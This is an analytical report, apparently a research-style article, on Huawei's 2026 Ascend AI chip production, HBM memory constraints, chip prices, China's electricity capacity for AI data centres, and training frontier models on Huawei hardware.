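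Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0, and presents both as its own HBM technologies without saying who makes them or how (Reuters, *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026). Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM, because the chip's bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies. It allows that CXMT may have designed something between HBM and conventional memory for Huawei. Either way, the 950PR probably doesn't use the HBM stacks whose supply limits production of the other chips.

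Huawei is also working on a new HBM design and is due to present a paper on it at a semiconductor conference in February 2027, according to an article on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!, *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The design won't affect output in 2026, because it can't add to supply until a factory can stack the memory in volume.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the number of chips that each source of memory allows. The figures below count each 950 as 0.505 H100e and each 910C as about 0.79 H100e. Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 by 16-bit speed.

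| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Huawei's lower-bandwidth memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output at 5.9 million chips and 23 million H100 equivalents, which puts Huawei's output at 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6%.

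Chips with foreign memory make up 43% of Huawei's computing power for the year. Chips with Chinese HBM make up 14%, equivalent to about 0.5% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei does somewhat better in memory bandwidth. Multiplying each chip's bandwidth by the numbers in the table gives the equivalent of about 1.15 million H100s, or 5% to 6% of Nvidia's total by the same measure. This may be the fairer comparison for a company that mainly wants to serve models to users.

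The 950PR is the largest entry in the table and has the weakest evidence. The news site Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of these chips, and Epoch AI adopted that figure after checking that CXMT could supply the memory. If Huawei made 500,000 chips instead, the total would fall to about 750,000 H100e.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate for smuggled memory is the most speculative. It treated any monthly revenue above the normal level at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted that revenue into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this trade had stopped, but that other channels might exist. The uncertainty has little effect on the total, because chips with smuggled memory supply less than 5% of Huawei's computing power in the model. Removing them would lower Huawei's output from 3.8%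 to 3.7% of Nvidia's.

An error in the estimated timing of CXMT's expansion could matter more. In the extreme case, removing both of Epoch AI's timing assumptions would quadruple the number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM, to 960,000. Huawei's total would then be about 1.24 million H100e, or 5.4% of Nvidia's. The increase would matter a lot to Chinese developers waiting for chips, but it would hardly change the comparison with the United States.

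Epoch AI also assumes that neither logic nor packaging runs out before HBM does. This is reasonable for the 910C and the 950DT. But HBM can't be what limits production of the 950PR if Epoch AI is right about that chip's memory. Huawei has raised the 950PR's price by about a third this year, so customers would probably have bought more at the old price. Something else must be holding back production, perhaps SMIC's capacity, packaging or the supply of ordinary DRAM. The 950PR is also less useful without decode chips alongside it, so a shortage of HBM can reduce how many 950PRs customers want.

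### Other forecasts

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, the same as Epoch AI's median. Earlier forecasts were lower. In September 2025, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, as quoted in IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each chip has two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's median.

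The forecast by Patel and colleagues was lower still. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and thought Huawei could not reach even a million chips without more foreign memory. They dismissed slower memory such as LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models and for serving them at scale. Huawei announced the 950PR ten days after their forecast. That chip accounts for most of the difference between their forecast and Epoch AI's, and the leftover stockpile accounts for most of the rest.

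The two forecasts roughly agree on Chinese HBM. If Huawei got 75% of 2 million stacks, used four per chip and lost a fifth in packaging, it would have 300,000 of its 950DTs, compared with Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000. But Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, so both forecasts could be wrong about CXMT in the same direction.

### Prices and shortages

Prices offer a separate check, since they come from buyers and sellers rather than from models of factories. The increases for Huawei's 950 chips mentioned earlier were part of a wider rise, according to three people who spoke to Reuters in September 2026:

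| Chip | Earlier price | Price in September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | About 167,000–208,000 yuan in July | Over 250,000 yuan | 20–50% |
| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000 yuan in January | Over 80,000 yuan | About a third |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000 yuan in January | Over 110,000 yuan | Over 20% |
| Cambricon 690 (not yet launched) | Not reported | Not reported | 20–30% since July |

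The July prices for the 950DT are calculated from the increase. Reuters' sources blamed the increase on the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market at several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

A Shenzhen broker quoted in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) said that a single unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in China by November, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, four stacks for a 950DT would cost $16,000, or 43% of the card's September price of $37,255. Memory costs could therefore explain most of the 950DT's price increase, at least for cards with smuggled HBM. They explain the increases for the 910C and 950PR less well, because the 910C uses memory that Huawei bought long ago and the 950PR probably uses no HBM. Those prices may have risen because customers who couldn't get one chip bid for another.

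The broker's price also casts doubt on Epoch AI's figure of $15 a gigabyte. HBM3E stacks usually hold 24 or 36 gigabytes, so $4,000 a stack is about $110 to $170 a gigabyte. Part of this is the middlemen's profit, and the distributors whose revenue Epoch AI examined would have charged less. But if their prices rose too, their revenue represents fewer chips than Epoch AI calculated.

Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend supply is still far from meeting domestic demand and that the company has no plans for a full expansion abroad, according to 虎嗅网. He urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes a similar admission at Huawei's annual conference in September. Rising prices support the claim of a shortage, though companies sometimes exaggerate shortages to hurry customers into ordering.

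Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027. According to Stan, The Information reported in early November that Huawei had told some customers the chip would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and had asked some of them to buy the memory themselves. Both memory makers told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

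The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the supply chain, but the technology site TechRadar pointed out that the report gave no shipment volumes or seizures. If the report is right, Huawei doesn't expect to have enough Chinese HBM for its best chip even a few months from now. Epoch AI's assumption that three quarters of this year's 950DTs use Chinese memory may then be too high.

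Huawei's own sales figures are too vague to test production estimates closely. The more than 1,000 systems mentioned earlier went to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), but David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, didn't say how many chips each contained. 1,000 full CloudMatrix systems would hold 384,000 910Cs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made 610,000 by the end of 2025 and would make another 430,000 in 2026. Wang's figure fits that estimate, but it would also fit a much lower one, because Huawei sells the chips in smaller systems too.

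### Cambricon and the other Chinese chipmakers

Huawei's domestic rivals include Cambricon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX, Biren, and the chip units of Baidu and Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power produced in China. Together with Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output, this implies that all other Chinese producers make roughly 220,000 H100e in 2026, for a national total of 1.1 million. That total is just under 5% of Nvidia's output.

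Huawei is the largest Chinese chip supplier to ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, followed by Cambricon and then Iluvatar CoreX, according to Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said that Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, partly by giving up chips meant for its own use. If the ranking is by number of chips, Huawei and Cambricon each supply ByteDance with more than 100,000. The companies' chips differ in speed, so these counts don't directly measure computing power.

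The smaller makers can add less to the national total than their growth suggests, because they need the same scarce parts as Huawei. In Epoch AI's model, they receive a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026, which leaves less for Huawei. Cambricon and Alibaba are already testing CXMT's HBM3E with their processors, according to TrendForce. The companies compete less for logic dies for now. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei's own factories to free some of SMIC's capacity for Cambricon and others, but the dies made with that capacity would still need memory to become finished chips.

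### Evidence that would narrow the range

The most useful missing number is how many working HBM stacks CXMT produces each month. It would replace Epoch AI's assumptions about how many wafers go to HBM, how quickly production increases and how much is lost in stacking. For example, if CXMT had delivered 4 million working stacks to Huawei by the autumn, Huawei could make about 800,000 950DTs with Chinese memory instead of 240,000.

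A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Taking apart several dozen 950DTs from different months would show how much of their memory is Chinese, and taking apart a single 950PR should be enough to show whether HiBL is a form of HBM.

Estimating the supply of logic dies requires knowing SMIC's yield on the 400-square-millimetre die and how many wafers it allocates to Huawei. At a 35% yield, a fifth of SMIC's capacity is more than enough for this year's chips. At 5%, the 950 alone would need about 31,000 wafers a month, about half of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expects, which would help explain Yu's complaint about competition with phones.

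Deliveries to large customers may be the first test of Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 chips for the year. TrendForce, citing a Bloomberg report, says that DeepSeek wants the 160,000 950DT chips it ordered mainly for inference, at a data centre still under construction. ByteDance and Huawei's own cloud service presumably want the same chip. If Huawei fills DeepSeek's order within a few months and supplies the others on a similar scale, the estimate is probably too low. If DeepSeek is still waiting in mid-2027, or has to find its own memory, the estimate may be too high.

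## Whether China has the electricity for weaker chips

All the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would need about 2 gigawatts of electricity. China added some 410 gigawatts of generating capacity in the past year, though much of it is wind and solar, which produce far less than their rated power on average. Electricity is therefore very unlikely to limit Chinese computing power today. Electricity supply would matter much more if China could make enough chips to match Nvidia, because Huawei's chips use about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computation.

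A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts. Anything that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours.

### China's power system

China had 4,160 GW of generating capacity at the end of October 2026, including 1,330 GW of solar and 710 GW of wind, according to official data in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That was 410 GW more than the 3,750 GW it had a year earlier (Xinhua, *China's installed power capacity up 17.3% by October end*, 2025). About 190 GW of the increase was solar and 120 GW was wind. The other 100 GW was mostly coal, gas, hydroelectric and nuclear plants.

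China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to official statistics reported in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* gives a lower figure of just over 9,500 TWh. This figure is for net demand, which probably excludes the electricity that power stations use themselves. By either measure, China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

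Data centres use only about 1% of China's electricity. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected in 2025 that their consumption would nearly triple between 2024 and 2030, rising by 175 TWh, which implies they used about 100 TWh in 2024. The table compares the IEA's forecasts for the two countries, with yearly growth averaged over 2026 to 2030.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in total electricity demand | 520 TWh | About 84 TWh |
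| Data centres' consumption in 2024 (implied) | About 100 TWh | About 185 TWh |
| Growth in data centres' consumption, 2024 to 2030 | 175 TWh | 240 TWh |
| Data centres' share of growth in total demand | About 6% | About 50% |

Even if China's data centres grew twice as fast as the IEA expects, they would account for only about an eighth of the country's new electricity demand. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars matter far more to Chinese power planners.

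### Nameplate capacity and reliable supply

The capacity figures are nameplate ratings, the most each plant can produce under ideal conditions. In the first ten months of 2026, the average Chinese plant generated as much electricity as it would in 2,406 hours at full power, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Those months contain 7,296 hours, so average output was 33% of the nameplate rating.

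The average was 214 hours, or about 8%, lower than in the same months of 2025. Since capacity rose by 10.9%, total output must have grown by only about 2%. That is surprisingly little, given that IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecast in July that Chinese demand would grow by 5.5% this year. The official hours may leave out small rooftop solar systems, which would explain some of the difference. But the fall in hours suggests that many existing plants could produce more if demand were higher.

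Over a year, a solar panel in China produces on average roughly an eighth of its rated capacity, and a wind turbine roughly a quarter. So the 310 GW of new wind and solar added last year will supply about 54 GW on average, and almost nothing on a calm night. An AI data centre runs day and night, so it also needs power from batteries or plants that operators can turn up on demand.

Grid planners therefore look at the reserve margin, the amount by which dependable capacity exceeds the year's highest demand. Excluding wind and solar, China had about 2,020 GW of capacity in October 2025. Of this, 1,510 GW was thermal plants, mainly coal-fired, according to the commodity data company Mysteel. Demand had peaked that July at just over 1,500 GW. This gives a margin of about a third, while American planners typically aim for around 15%.

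The Chinese figure is too high, because it assumes that every plant is working and every reservoir is full. In 2022 a drought cut hydroelectric output in Sichuan so severely that the province ordered factories to close. Surplus power in one province also can't always reach another. China's power industry federation expects supply to meet demand nationally in 2026 but to be tight in some regions in summer, according to Zhitong Finance's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*.

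### Why American data centres wait for power

American electricity demand is growing at more than twice the rate of the past decade, according to the IEA, and new data centres often have to wait for a grid connection. Some developers are building their own gas-fired power stations instead. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes several drawbacks. To supply a data centre reliably from its own gas plant, a developer has to build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so building a plant may be no faster than waiting for the grid. Satellite images showed that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects.

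The IEA still expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 GW to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers accept the extra cost because they have, or expect to have, expensive chips to run. American companies' electricity problem may well slow them down, but they have it partly because they can buy so many chips.

### The Horinger data centre

Few Chinese companies publish how much computing power or electricity their data centres have, so Epoch AI used satellite images to examine Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the method.

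Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building can't run more of them than its cooling equipment can handle. Analysts can see that equipment from above, so they count and measure the cooling towers and chillers and estimate how much heat each can remove. The total is an estimate of the building's IT power.

Horinger has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few or no visible cooling units. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so buildings with so little cooling probably contain other equipment. That leaves four finished buildings in the West and South zones, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts (MW).

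Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured ghost images, which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. There were also cars parked outside one building. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives this timeline, in which the last two rows are forecasts:

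| Date | Change | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First building running | 42 | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Second building running | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building running | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Fourth building running | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Fifth building running | 351 | 141,000 |

The table lists the four existing buildings at 216 MW instead of 286 MW because Epoch AI allows for empty racks. Occupancy in the area is reportedly about 76%.

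To convert electricity into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. That gives about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B. At 0.76 H100e per 910C, the total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The range is wide because an error at any step carries through to the total. As a check, Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger would have used about 11% of all 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which seems plausible for one of Huawei's main sites.

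The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. One report mentions plans for as many as 50 buildings at Horinger, but Epoch AI could not confirm the plans.

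Horinger shows no sign of an electricity shortage. The fifth building will reportedly have room for 100,000 Huawei 950 chips, equal to nearly a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects the company to make this year.

### Electricity per unit of computing power

Horinger's IT power divided by its computing power is:

170,000 kW ÷ 81,000 H100e ≈ 2.1 kW per H100e

Epoch AI used the electricity estimate to work out the number of chips, so the ratio is not an independent measurement. An error in the assumed power of a 910C would distort it. If the 910C used 20% more power than Epoch AI assumes, Horinger would have fewer chips and the true ratio would be about 2.5 kW.

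SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* compares Huawei's 384-chip system with Nvidia's then-current 72-chip Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72. Huawei's system draws 4.1 times as much power in total, but 2.5 times as much per unit of 16-bit arithmetic, 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per gigabyte of memory. So Huawei's power disadvantage is smaller in decode, where bandwidth matters most, than in training.

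Dividing Horinger's power per H100e by 2.5 gives about 0.84 kW for the Nvidia rack. If Colossus 2 also uses 0.84 kW per H100e, it needs between five and six times Horinger's electricity for 14 times the computing power.

Newer Nvidia chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Nvidia claims that Rubin has 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, according to Epoch AI. If that held for 8-bit arithmetic, a Rubin rack would need about 0.16 kW per H100e, but companies usually make such claims for the workloads that suit their chips best.

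Huawei's newer chips may need more electricity than its older ones for the same 8-bit work. In Epoch AI's forecast, Horinger's fifth building adds 135 MW and 37,000 H100e, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. Each new 950DT would use about 1.8 kW, including its share of the server and network, compared with 1.6 kW for the older 910C, which is faster in 8-bit arithmetic.

### How much electricity would replace Nvidia's chips

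The argument that energy makes up for weak chips can now be quantified. The table below uses Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026. It adds 20% to the IT power for cooling and other overhead, and assumes that all the chips run at full power all year, which somewhat overstates their consumption.

| Chips | H100e | IT power (GW) | With overhead (GW) | Yearly use (TWh) | Share of China's yearly demand growth |
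|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 19 | 4% |
| Enough Huawei chips to match Nvidia's 2026 output | 23 million | 48 | 58 | 508 | 98% |
| Nvidia's 2026 output, at the Blackwell ratio | 23 million | 19 | 23 | 203 | 39% |

China could easily power all the chips Huawei makes. Even leaving out wind and solar, it adds 2.2 GW of capacity about every eight days. If the 950DT's higher ratio applied to every 950 chip, Huawei's output would need about 2.7 GW of IT power instead of 1.8 GW, which China could still easily supply.

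Matching Nvidia with Huawei's chips would take 58 GW. That is only 14% of the nameplate capacity that China added last year, but it is more than half of the 100 GW that didn't depend on wind or sun. It would roughly double the yearly growth in China's electricity demand. At the 950DT's ratio, the IT power alone would be over 80 GW. China might manage this for a year or two by running existing plants harder, but the electricity would not be a minor concern. China would also need 26 times as many chips as Huawei makes.

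Even with cheap electricity, Huawei's chips cost more to power than Nvidia's. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with many data centres, the price can be as low as 0.35 yuan (5.2 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. At that price, one H100e at Horinger's ratio would use about $5,700 of electricity over five years, including overhead. An Nvidia rack in the United States would use about $3,500 per H100e at the 8 cents assumed earlier. The Chinese operator pays a third less per kilowatt-hour but needs 2.5 times as much electricity per H100e.

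As in the earlier H100 example, the equipment costs far more than the electricity. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e, so five years of electricity would add around 7%. Electricity prices are higher in eastern China, and some local governments subsidise electricity for data centres that use domestic chips, but doubling or halving the price would change the total cost by only a few per cent.

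### Whether the electricity is in the right place

China's best wind and solar resources are in the north and west, while most of its people and companies are in the east. Anders Hove points out that power is harder to get in eastern cities, where most data centres still are. This is a fair objection to any argument based on national electricity totals. Companies can send the electricity east or move the data centres west.

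Sending electricity a long way requires ultra-high-voltage lines. At a higher voltage, a line carries the same power with less current, so it loses less energy as heat. China is investing more in these lines, according to Zhitong Finance, but a line takes years to plan and build, and other customers in the east want the power too.

Moving the data centres is often easier. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so 1,500 kilometres adds about 15 milliseconds to a round trip. A chatbot user experiences this extra delay once per request, since the tokens then arrive in a steady stream. Training doesn't involve users. The applications that need a nearby data centre, such as some financial trading and industrial control, are a small part of AI computing.

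Ulanqab, a computing hub, is a four-hour drive from Beijing, and data travels between the two cities in less than 5 milliseconds, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and ByteDance have set up there. In one development zone alone, nearly 30,000 workers are building 22 computing projects.

The city's data centres used 4.3 TWh of electricity in 2025, and officials expect them to use 9 TWh in 2026, an average of about 1 GW. A local official said the surrounding area has room for another 10 GW of wind and solar, which could produce more than 30 TWh a year, or about 3.4 GW on average. Assuming 20% overhead and Horinger's ratio, this could run about 1.4 million H100e on average, though not necessarily in every hour. That is over one and a half times Huawei's 2026 output.

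Construction in Ulanqab seems to be well ahead of the chip supply. Envision, a Chinese energy company, has finished a building there that it says can run a million AI chips together, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). Huawei will make only about 1.5 million chips in 2026. A building full of 910Cs would draw about 1.9 GW, nearly twice the current average use of all the city's data centres. A local power shortage is therefore possible if the chips arrive before the new wind farms and power lines, but for now the building is more likely to be short of chips than of electricity.

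DeepSeek's plans are on a similar scale. In August it was discussing a data centre of about 1 GW with the Ulanqab authorities, though neither side had committed to it. The 160,000 Huawei chips it reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia would need only about a third of that power. One gigawatt could power about 470,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, more than Epoch AI expects the company to make this year.

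### Rules on renewable power, efficiency and water

The Chinese government wants new data centres in its designated computing hubs, which include the Horinger area and Ulanqab, to get at least 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. A data centre drawing 1 GW all year would need about 7 TWh of renewable electricity to comply. At the yield officials expect around Ulanqab, generating that much would take about 2.3 GW of wind and solar capacity.

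For all of Huawei's 2026 output, the same rule would require about 5 GW of wind and solar, less than 2% of what China added last year. Matching Nvidia would require about 135 GW, or 44% of last year's additions, and more where there is less wind. The quota would then compete with China's other uses for renewable power.

Xinhua reports that data centres in the Horinger New Area get 85% of their electricity from green energy. This is probably a yearly total, since wind and solar can't supply that share in every hour. A data centre can meet a yearly green-energy quota by using coal power on calm nights and making up for it later, but it would need enormous batteries to meet an hourly one.

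China also limits overhead. New data centres in the hubs must keep their power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, at or below 1.2. The 20% overhead assumed above comes from this limit. Meeting it is easier in Inner Mongolia, where outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months of the year. But PUE doesn't measure how efficiently the chips compute, so a hall full of 910Cs can meet the limit as easily as one full of Blackwells, even though it uses 2.5 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic.

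Water is a more local problem. Cooling towers evaporate water, and Inner Mongolia is dry. Ulanqab doesn't let data centres use groundwater for cooling. The operator VNET says its site there uses only reclaimed water and sprays it only on the hottest days. Closed cooling systems reduce the need for water further but require more equipment and electricity. These accounts come from companies and officials who want to attract investment, so they may understate the difficulty. Still, a water shortage would more likely push data centres to other places or other cooling methods than limit China's total computing power.

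### When electricity would start to bind

A rough national threshold follows from the figures above:

1. China added about 100 GW of capacity other than wind and solar in the past year.
2. The IEA expects demand to grow by 4.9% a year. If the peak of 1,500 GW grows at the same rate, it will rise by about 74 GW a year.
3. That leaves about 26 GW a year for additional AI data centres, or about 22 GW of IT power.
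4. At 2.1 kW per H100e, this would run about 10 million H100e. At the 3.6 kW implied for the 950DT, it would run about 6 million.

Electricity would probably start to matter nationally once China was installing 6 to 10 million H100e of domestic chips a year, which is 7 to 12 times Huawei's 2026 output. Above that level, China would have to use up its reserve margin, build more power stations or take electricity from other users. The real threshold is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out wind, solar and batteries at peak times and assumes that China can't draw on its present reserve. Some cities, especially in the east, could run short much sooner.

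Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 would pass the threshold. If China's memory makers increased the wafers they devote to HBM 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. At Horinger's ratio, those chips would need 25 to 38 GW of IT power. However, China would have several years to prepare, and Huawei's chips might use less electricity by then.

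## Whether frontier models can be trained and run on Huawei chips

Chinese developers already use Huawei's chips to serve leading models to paying customers, but training those models on the chips is harder. In June 2026, none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, according to *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, using less computing power.

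### Why software affects speed

Engineers measure how well a training run uses its chips by the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. A rule of thumb puts that arithmetic at six operations per parameter per token, so:

share of peak = 6 × parameters used per token × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

Chips lose time waiting for data or repeating work, and software largely determines how much. A compiler turns the description of a model into instructions for the chip. Kernels are small programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and a badly written one fetches data from memory more often than necessary. A communication library moves results between chips, ideally while the chips are computing something else.

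Better kernels can make a chip run a model much faster. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 on several makes of chip when it came out in April 2026. AMD's MI355X initially produced one or two tokens a second for each user. Within a month, AMD's engineers had raised its output more than a hundredfold, mostly by replacing generic code with kernels written for the chip.

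Huawei's Pangu team, which develops the company's own models, describes similar work on Ascend chips in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The shares below are calculated from the paper's starting point and relative gains.

| Software change (cumulative) | Share of peak in training |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Less repeated calculation to save memory | 21.9% |
| Communication during computation | 24.3% |
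| Faster instructions from the servers' ordinary processors | 28.2% |
| Small kernels merged into larger ones | 30.0% |

Together, these changes did as much for the run as 59% more chips would have done at the original efficiency.

Figures like these usually leave out time lost to failures, which grows with the number of chips. Suppose each chip stops the job once every five years on average, and each stop wastes 15 minutes. A cluster of 8,192 chips would run for more than five hours between failures and lose less than 5% of its time. A cluster of 50,000 chips would run for about 53 minutes between failures and lose over a fifth of its time. Good recovery software reduces the time lost by saving copies of the model often, finding the faulty chip quickly and restarting without it.

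### CANN

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA and includes the compiler, kernels and communication library for Ascend chips. Huawei first released it in 2018. Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

The chips are also hard to program. An Ascend chip has separate cores for matrix and vector work, each running its own code, and a programmer has to keep both busy. The matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so a model with dimensions that aren't multiples of 16 wastes part of it. The Pangu team recommends dimensions that are multiples of 256.

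The Ascend 950 makes one part of this easier. Ascend's vector cores have traditionally used a style called SIMD, in which one instruction applies to a whole row of numbers. This works well for regular data but is clumsy when each number needs different treatment, as when a model sends tokens to different experts. In CUDA, a programmer writes instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs thousands of copies, each of which can read from its own place in memory. The 950 supports this style, called SIMT, as well as SIMD, so CUDA programmers can keep more of their habits, although they still have to adapt and tune their code. The 950 also has a separate engine for communication, so its computing cores can do less of that work.

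Huawei began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025 to attract outside developers. It also contributed a plug-in system to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, so that new models can run on Ascend with little extra work. DeepSeek, a Huawei customer, made a larger contribution on September 30, 2026, when it released Ascend support for six of its software tools, including those for matrix multiplication and for communication between experts (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*).

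One of these tools, FlashMLA, reaches up to 98.5% of the hardware's peak in a type of attention calculation, according to *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. A whole training run uses a much smaller share of the chip's peak because it also includes slower operations, communication and waiting.

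### Training runs on Chinese chips

The best-documented runs are Huawei's own. Developers have published much less about the later ones.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Chips | Duration | Share of peak | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (April 2025) | 135 billion | 135 billion | 8,192 Ascend | Not stated | Over 52% | Huawei paper |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (May 2025) | 718 billion | 39 billion | About 6,000 Ascend | Not stated | 30% | Huawei paper |
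| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | 1.6 trillion | About 48 billion | Over 50,000 Chinese chips, make not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Company statement |
| Xing4.1-Preview (November 2026) | 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Not stated | Not stated | Company statement, via the press |

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model that was trained on 13.2 trillion tokens and uses all its parameters for every token. By the rule of thumb, its pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The chips had 64 gigabytes of memory each, like the older Ascend 910B. If they ran at 52% of the 910B's peak speed, the run would have taken 10 to 15 weeks without interruptions. The paper reports no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in a model's error that can ruin a run.

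Pangu Ultra MoE used a smaller share of the chips' peak computing speed, probably because its tokens had to move between experts on different chips. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or a trillion in about eight days. In Huawei's tests, the model roughly matched DeepSeek's R1, which was released four months earlier. It scored 81.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%.

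In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei succeeded with Pangu Ultra MoE after using simulations to search about 10,000 model designs for one that suited Ascend chips, whereas DeepSeek had built its models and software around Nvidia's.

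DeepSeek hasn't said which chips it used to train V4, whose largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters. Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, a smaller version, according to AI Proem's *Part 2*, but "training" could mean only post-training. Zero Future Tech's *DeepSeek V4* says pre-training almost certainly ran on Nvidia chips, though it infers this from the maturity of Nvidia's CUDA software. DeepSeek's technical paper says the company tested its method of dividing experts among chips on both Nvidia hardware and Huawei's Ascend hardware.

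In July 2026, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked online. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) concludes that this many chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but that the leak doesn't show where V4's pre-training took place.

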